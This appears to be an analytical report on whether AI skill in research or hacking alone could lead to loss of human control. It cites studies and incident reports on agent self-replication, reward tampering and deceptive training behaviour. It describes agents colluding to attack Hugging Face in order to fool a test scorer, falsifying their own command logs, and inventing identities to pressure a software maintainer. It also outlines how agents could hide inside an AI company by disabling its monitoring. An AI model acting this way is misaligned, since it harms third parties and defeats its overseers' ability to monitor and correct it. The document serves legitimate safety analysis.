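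They doubt this because the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but eventually no model does much better than the seasonal average. They think business and politics are similar, so extra intelligence helps most over intermediate time spans, and an AI engineer would be worth more than an AI chief executive. They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

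The test scores are weak evidence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to the essay, pointed out that executives also depend on experience and on abilities that the tests measure poorly, and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. The argument from unpredictability is better, but another commenter found a gap in it. Weather stays within a fixed range, whereas money and technology accumulate, so a planner can gain by acquiring them even if it can't predict how it will use them.

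Barak and Edelman also argue that training gets harder very quickly as tasks get longer. If every action carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. This obstacle has not stopped software horizons from growing since then from minutes to many hours. It may still be serious for tasks that developers can't reset and retry as they can with a program or a chess position, such as tasks that affect a company's reputation.

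Christiano agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined tasks. His main objection was that short-term training can produce long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code by running the code and watching what users report in the first hour. This rewards good code, but also code that hides faults or fakes the reports. Months later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that people will never catch, which is a long-term goal nobody intended. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

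Christiano also thought an AI that already had some long-term goal might behave well in training so that training would not change the goal. He gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. Edelman answered that much of the harm from tampering would fall on companies, as it does with dishonest employees, so they would try to prevent it. He also thought deception would have to arise extremely consistently to defeat the essay's argument. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much less bad, but thought it would still be a problem because people might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive.

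If Christiano is right, loss of control remains possible, but task length becomes a worse measure of the risk, and a short horizon would be poor evidence of safety. He says both problems could arise in an AI that is no better than a person at long-term planning, and the second could arise even if the AI is worse at it. The AI would cause harm by using its skill at short tasks to defeat each check that people made.

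### Length and difficulty

Human working time is a convenient unit, but it combines the number of steps in a task with how hard they are. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. By that definition, an hour of filling in forms is a long task, while an hour spent finding the key idea in a proof may be a short one. On METR's scale, both are one-hour tasks. An agent's time horizon can therefore rise because it has become better at hard steps, even if it is no better at carrying out many steps in a row.

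A commenter on Ngo's post compared summarising a 10,000-page book with working out the design principles of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Each might take a person a month, but the commenter expected language models to manage the first soon and the second never, at least without new algorithms. Ngo replied that models would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but would do so closer together in time than people would expect without his framework. He added that a passable summary is well below the standard a good expert would reach in a month. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the framework hard to test unless someone specifies in advance how close together these advances must be.

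### How failures build up during a task

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why agents fail more often at longer tasks, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, summarises. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = exp(−λt)

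where λ is the hazard, or rate of failure. The agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, equal to 0.693/λ. With a half-life of 12 hours, it completes half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 48-hour tasks. For a 99% chance of success, the task can be only about ten minutes long.

The model shows what is at stake between length and breadth. If each domain has its own hazard, a project that needs t₁ hours of one kind of work, t₂ of another and so on succeeds with probability

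P = exp(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + … + λₙtₙ))

Suppose a project needs ten hours of software work and one hour of negotiation, and an agent's half-life is 12 hours in software and ten minutes in negotiation (these numbers are invented). The agent's chance of success is 0.9%, and perfecting its software skills would raise that only to 1.6%. A long software horizon is therefore a poor guide to success on such a project. If failures in every domain came mostly from a shared inability to stay on course, however, improving that ability would lower all the failure rates together, and the software horizon would be a useful guide to progress in other domains. The large measured gaps between domains show that failure rates differ, but not whether they fall together.

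Later analyses using a Weibull curve suggested that the hazard isn't constant. In this curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), s sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. According to Zhao, Fergus Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' hazards decline systematically. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and κ at 0.7, an agent would have a 16% chance of completing a 48-hour task, compared with 6% if the hazard were constant. A falling hazard would also fit the idea that agents get oriented and recover from errors.

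Zhao argues that time-horizon curves cannot establish this, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours, and the hazard within each task never changes. The average success rate falls by 55% as task length increases from zero to four hours, but by only a further 21% from four to eight. The hazard appears to decline only because the easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes. Zhao proves that whenever an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. The agent in the earlier example, with horizons of 12 minutes and one hour, meets this condition.

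Repeated runs help show whether an agent's hazard changes over the course of a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls, the agent is more likely to succeed at the two-hour task than at both one-hour runs, and if it rises, less likely. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five leading models in METR's older release, including o3 and GPT-5, the results pointed to a rising hazard.

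The second finding is less secure than the first. In the newer release, three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison showed the same pattern, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that a task's difficulty doesn't depend on its length in other ways, which can't be confirmed from the data. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound as an agent works, or only that tasks get harder for AI faster than the time people need for them increases. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao suggests running the same task repeatedly at several lengths and planting errors to see whether agents recover.

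## The case that skill in AI research alone is enough

A system that gets better at one narrow skill usually doesn't gain others. AI research may be an exception, because it produces other AI systems. A system that was good only at AI research could not bargain with a supplier or run a warehouse, but it might be able to build a successor that could. Bostrom made an early version of this argument when he wrote that skill at improving intelligence can yield the other superpowers on his list. If this is right, the specialist in the five-skill example needs only enough skill at AI research to replace itself with a generalist.

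### The chain from coding to broad successors

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, applies the argument to a fictional AI company. AI systems first take over the programming involved in AI research. Later systems take over the research itself, including the choice of experiments. Progress speeds up, and the company soon has successors that outperform people at nearly everything, including persuasion and strategy. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises the darker ending as one in which AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and people have no real chance of controlling their future.

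Coding is the step in this chain that is furthest along. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's figures for its Claude models. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and speeding up code is a research task whose results are unusually easy to check.

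Research also involves deciding which ideas should get scarce computing power and working out why an experiment failed. AI would have to do both to automate research fully, but progress can speed up well before then, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking this. An assistant that does half of a researcher's work can help produce the next model sooner, even if it can't replace anybody.

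According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, in some economic models automated AI research would compress many years of progress into months. The resulting systems wouldn't necessarily be broadly competent, since they could be better at AI research but just as specialized as the AI that built them.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's summary, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the data included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, computing power by area, headcount, code volume, spending on agents and internal staff surveys. METR also held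 about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this scale before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

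METR's overall judgment allows for a wider range than that interval. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's account of the findings, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

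Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interpreted METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the doubling, if real, happened before AI had taken over the research.

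The public can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

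### Doubts about the doubling

Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for this jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had similarly suggested that models after Mythos Preview might return to a slower pace once compute was back on trend.

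Results from later models are evidence against this explanation, though they don't rule it out. Anthropic first described a one-time jump, but in November 2026 it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, that a change of slope now fitted the scores better. METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave a factor of about two.

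Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. It also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. He may be right, but outsiders will find this hard to judge. Some acceleration at Anthropic looks well supported. The factor of two is less well supported, and AI's 80% share is the least supported of the main figures, because the public evidence for it is largely timing and researchers' accounts of their own work.

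### The companies' own measures

AI companies publish several measures of how far AI has taken over or sped up their research, and the measures count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy threshold | Whether AI has doubled the pace of capabilities progress | Met, according to Anthropic in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February |
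| Anthropic's merged code | Code per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's staff polls | How many times more productive staff feel with the best internal model | About 12 in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction | Reached, according to OpenAI in September 2026 |

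Anthropic's threshold is the closest to METR's measure. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

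Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its August risk report. METR agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic then reported in the Mythos 5.2 system card, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. A day later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

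However, the judgment about Mythos 5.2 was very close. According to thezvi, the system card's central estimate was 1.88, and 32 of 100 repeated fits gave 2 or more. He rightly objects that nobody could be confident from this evidence that the true value is below 2. A safety rule that depends on the difference between 1.88 and 2 requires more precision than the measurement has.

The R&D Automation Index measures a share of work, not the speed of research. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. For research to run twice as fast, most of the speedup would therefore have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, which fits what staff told METR. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index, as it acknowledged when it published the figures in September.

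Code volume and staff polls are weaker evidence. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR treats the polls, which staff answered quickly on the messaging service Slack, as very weak evidence. OpenAI's milestone concerns a system that still needs direction. Its goal for March 2028 is a system that can itself advance research in deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

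### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that doubling the overall rate of progress takes far more than doubling research labour. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms, and AI has sped up only algorithmic progress. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

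Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling or tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much. By this she means something like letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside, which helps more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher.

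The estimate depends heavily on its starting figure for the speed-up in progress. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as Ord suggests, the same steps give a roughly threefold gain in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, but the polls are so weak that the agreement means little.

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold productivity gain from AI very unlikely. It counted a gain as fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI help in exchange for every technical employee being able to do four hours of work in each hour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has since said he was seriously wrong to expect so little acceleration in 2026.

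Kwa (2026) reached a lower figure from the code data. He calculates that if each line is worth as much as before, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post considered a case where coding used to take half of the working time and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Output could then at most double, even if coding took no time, and people would have no use for eight times as much code. Either staff are using faster coding to try many more ideas, or much of the extra code is worth little.

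Faster progress could also speed up later progress. Suppose each two years' worth of progress takes half as long as the last. Anthropic has just made two years' worth in one year, so the next two years' worth would take six months, the following two would take three, and all future progress in the series would fit within a year. Cotra's naive extrapolation also reaches superintelligence within a year. But if each stretch took 80% as long as the last, the coming year would bring only about 2.6 years' worth of progress. The public evidence doesn't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

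Computing power is the most obvious limit. In Cotra's model, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress a second time without more compute for experiments requires another fourfold increase in labour. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power, extra labour adds nothing once all the machines are in use. METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found nothing likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the details.

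### Whether faster research brings breadth

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer ones. AECI focuses on work that a program or marking scheme can check. The investigation is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the resulting systems gain the skills that current systems lack.

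Suppose that at the old pace some domain, such as negotiation, would take two years to reach the level that software has reached today. If all progress doubles in speed, it gets there in one year. But part of the two years may consist of waiting for people, markets or machines to respond. If that part is a fraction f of the total and AI speeds up the rest by a factor s, the delay in years is

T = 2 × ((1 − f)/s + f)

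| Share of time spent waiting for feedback | Delay if the rest is twice as fast | Delay if the rest is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| A quarter | 15 months | 7.8 months |
| Half | 18 months | 13.2 months |
| All | 24 months | 24 months |

If half of a two-year delay is spent waiting, even infinitely fast research would leave a delay of one year. Software would keep improving during that year, so the gap between the two skills could widen even as both improved.

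AI systems should be able to learn skills with digital feedback without much waiting. A system can practise hacking on copies of real software, or bookkeeping on old accounts, thousands of times in parallel. It can learn persuasion from transcripts and from users who respond within minutes, but finding out whether a business partner still trusts it after a year takes a year. A trading system can train on decades of price records, although these don't show how other traders would have reacted to its trades. Robots can practise in simulation, but somebody eventually has to try them on real objects.

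A company can reduce the share of time it spends waiting for results by running a thousand trials side by side, if it can afford the people or machines. Research might also produce systems that learn from fewer trials, which is probably the best reply to the objection that feedback is slow. This reply is weaker where each trial is long and depends on the one before, as with the ten-year company strategies that Barak and Edelman discuss.

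Expert teams tested Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Help with desk work grew quickly while the plans stayed far from practical, which is slight evidence that the missing knowledge has to come from laboratories. But these are graders' impressions of a few teams, and better judgment might have improved the plans without new experiments.

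AI may also improve at tasks it now does badly. In 2021 language models could write short snippets of code at best and could not reliably do arithmetic. By 2025 agents were writing programs on their own, and in 2026 AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. That record is a reason to expect negotiation and planning to improve too. But answers in code and mathematics are comparatively easy to check, so the record is weaker evidence of future progress in skills that depend on slow feedback, and it doesn't show when those skills would improve.

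### What a research system still depends on

AI research takes computing power, electricity, data and money as well as skill. Inside a company, the system is like Lazear's employee, and people supply the rest because they want the next model. An escaped copy would have to steal or buy enough computing power to train a successor, so it would need to be good at hacking or business before its research skill was of much use.

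The argument is most convincing when the company cooperates. A research system can then produce broader successors without taking over any servers, because the company builds and runs them willingly. People lose control only if those successors have goals their makers didn't intend and are broadly capable enough to resist correction. Until then, people can refuse to start the next training run, but they need to notice the problem first. Rodriguez points out that each faster cycle leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next.

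An AI research system that tried to choose its successor's goals itself would also have to deceive the people checking its work, which takes a second skill. This becomes less of an obstacle as companies hand more of the checking to AI.

Companies would have to test for breadth more often if AI research sped up. If two years of progress took six months, a company that tested its models once a year could go from a narrow research assistant to a much broader system between tests.

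## The case that skill in hacking alone is enough

Hacking, like AI research, may be an exception to the rule that a narrow skill stays narrow, because a system that is good at it could take what other people's skills have produced. It could break into servers instead of running a business to get them, and read people's email instead of persuading them to reveal their plans. Banks, power companies and police forces all depend on computers, so on this view a good enough hacker could reach most of what it needs over the internet.

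The argument works only if hacking can replace nearly every other skill. In the five-skill example, a system that was excellent at one skill and poor at the other four had almost no chance under the product rule. If its strong skill were hacking, and hacking could substitute for each of the other four at a level of 0.7, the chance would rise to 24%. If hacking could substitute for only three of them, the chance would be 1.7%.

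AI has also improved faster at hacking than at most other dangerous skills. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives two reasons: attackers work entirely online, and developers find it easiest to train skills whose results they can check, such as coding. It adds that AI can supply only some of the resources a harmful act needs. For example, AI can write propaganda without having an audience, or give laboratory advice without having the materials.

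A hacker can skip some steps by stealing what they would have produced, though this is easier for some steps than others. Hijacking a news account provides an audience, at least until the owner takes the account back. Breaking into a laboratory's computers doesn't provide the lab's materials or carry out its experiments.

### A simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

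AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the later counts.

| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
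| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. On the first range, the difference between the two Mythos versions could be luck, because with ten attempts each, the 95% intervals for three and six successes are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. The progress since Opus 4.6 is less likely to be luck. If the steps were independent, a model would have to complete each one about 98.4% of the time to finish the range 60% of the time.

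These results show long-horizon skill within a single domain. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. An agent that completes the range has shown that it can take over a small company's undefended machines, but not that it could keep control of them for a day after the company noticed.

### Copying to new machines

An AI system that could copy itself onto other people's computers would be much harder to switch off, because people would have to find every copy. AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests the skills this would take, using 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copying the model onto new machines, and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services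 require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups, but a pass required only one success in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 7% of them would pass more than half the time.

AISI later reported results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with copying themselves and persisting. One would expect roughly the reverse if hacking were the easy part and business the obstacle. However, the tasks were simplified, and buying a server in a test is much easier than earning the money to pay for it every month. AISI also cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends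 Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in reality.

RepliBench scores each skill separately, while *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests hacking and copying together. The researchers, from the AI safety group Palisade Research, told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Their 2025 predecessors, Opus 4 and GPT-5, succeeded in 6% and 0%.

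Opus and GPT installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, instead of themselves, because their own weights stay on their makers' computers. Qwen models also copied themselves unaided, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one demonstration, that model broke into three machines in succession, in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

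But the targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers had supplied machines with enough computing power to run the model. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. It also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who likens the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less impressive results against a company with even moderate monitoring.

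Copies also have to spread faster than people delete them. In a separate series of tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of first attempts, 9% of attempts from a machine that an agent had already taken over, and 6% at the next stage. At 9%, a copy would need about 11 attempts to leave one successor on average. If people usually found and deleted copies before they had made that many attempts, the copies would die out. The same is true of an ordinary computer worm, but a worm can run on almost any office computer, whereas even the smaller Qwen models ran on a specialised processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

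According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has removed self-replication from the thresholds that trigger one of its stricter sets of safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on that skill.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through the test. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass, and found that they could leave each other messages through a service they all used to install software.

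METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They relied heavily on other people's property, including 14 Hugging Face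 users' login credentials that had been exposed online, a stranger's storage account, and a computer someone else was renting from a cloud company.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' messages, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought down the software service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had built a new message board.

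The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. Many agents' runs ended around the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. It stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the model mainly involved, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

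On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. So an attack can continue even when no single agent runs for long, and stopping the agents doesn't necessarily undo what they did.

### What the attack shows about skill

OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses and combined them with stolen credentials. This is strong evidence of hacking skill, and it comes from a real company's network, which lacks the simplifications of AISI's range.

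But the attack also involved skills other than hacking. The agents divided up work, settled conflicts over shared tools and passed on discoveries. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents with little working time left and pressed them to risk failing their own tasks for the group. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, so the attack doesn't show what hacking skill would achieve without either. Task length mattered too, because agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

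The agents' judgment was much worse than their hacking. Within hours of setting up the board, they found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. They didn't use it because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company for information about a check that wasn't running. OpenAI's report says the agents achieved their objectives, but METR found that in the period it studied, they never achieved the main one, which was to find a general way to fool the scorer.

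### When hacking ran into people

Two weeks later, in a smaller incident at AISI, an agent moved from targeting computers to targeting people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

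In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Someone had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers, who refused. AISI detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

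The case is a small example of the weakest-link model. The agent could write the code but failed to persuade the person whose consent it needed to get the code accepted. This is only partly reassuring, since AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The agent also needed to persuade only one person, and might have succeeded with a less careful one.

Two months later, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this general kind, through software that others rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

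### What keeping control would have taken

Both incidents were containment failures, and in the Hugging Face case people took more than two weeks to find everything. The agents would have needed several more things to turn either incident into a lasting loss of control.

| Requirement | What agents showed | Skills needed besides hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model beyond its owner's reach | Qwen copied itself between undefended test machines | Few |
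| Computing power | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers for about two days, but the models themselves ran on OpenAI's computers | Few at first, then money if owners reclaim their machines |
| Income | Neither incident report describes any | Finance or business |
| Identity | Agents used other people's logins and opened accounts under false names | Deceiving people and passing identity checks |
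| Withstanding a response | Agents lost their access within days once people acted | Planning, anticipating opponents, perhaps keeping hardware running |

Identity checks may not be much of an obstacle to AI agents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet service companies during AISI's test, getting past four checks meant to keep out automated programs. However, agents also tried to open accounts on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded. Opening a free account is also far easier than passing a bank's checks or convincing a business partner over several months.

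Hacking might also replace income. A system that can always steal more computing power doesn't need to pay for it, whether or not it can earn money honestly. But hacking can't easily replace ownership, because a thief keeps a server only until the owner notices, while a paying customer can usually keep it for as long as the money lasts. For example, Hugging Face had already replaced two of its stolen credentials by the time OpenAI warned it. An agent that relies on stolen resources therefore has to keep stealing faster than its victims recover, while they learn its methods and ask others for help.

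According to a 2025 study cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an agent's ability to copy itself matters much less than its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools and networks.

### Hiding inside an AI company

Defenders of the hacking argument can reply that a system might not need to leave the AI company's computers. If agents took over some of those computers and disabled the monitoring, the company would keep paying for the electricity and hardware without knowing what they were being used for. The agents would not need their own income or identity, and they would also be close to the training of the next model. This plan requires far fewer skills than surviving on the open internet, so it is the most plausible way that hacking could be nearly enough.

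The argument that skill in hacking alone is enough depends on agents staying hidden, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. The cases it noticed were small tests, but it can't rule out having missed better-disguised ones. As of 13 July, the agents had not found a way to change earlier records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered output in transcripts from OpenAI, unless the two reports refer to different records.

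The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, and their traffic had already drawn attention by bringing down the service they depended on. People eventually found and stopped them, but this is weak evidence of how people would fare against agents that were trying to hide. To stay hidden for months, agents would also need more than technical skill. They would have to know what staff expect to see, keep their stories consistent and keep other agents from drawing attention.

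Hacking skill has already been enough for agents to harm a real company, and that harm is well documented. Agents have not yet used it to keep control of anything when people knew about them and wanted it back. The evidence that they can't is weaker, because the agents were mostly trying to pass a test and had little reason to stay once it was over. AISI is adding active defenders to its ranges. How long an agent keeps its access after the defenders discover it would be a better measure of loss-of-control risk than whether it completes all 32 steps.

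## How time horizons differ from one domain to another

If staying on course over a long task is a general skill, an AI system's time horizons in different domains should be close together, or at least rise together. If each domain needs its own skills, horizons in some domains should stay far below the software horizon for years. The result could also be mixed, with horizons starting at different levels but rising at the same rate. In that case, the software horizon would give early warning of what systems will later do in other domains.

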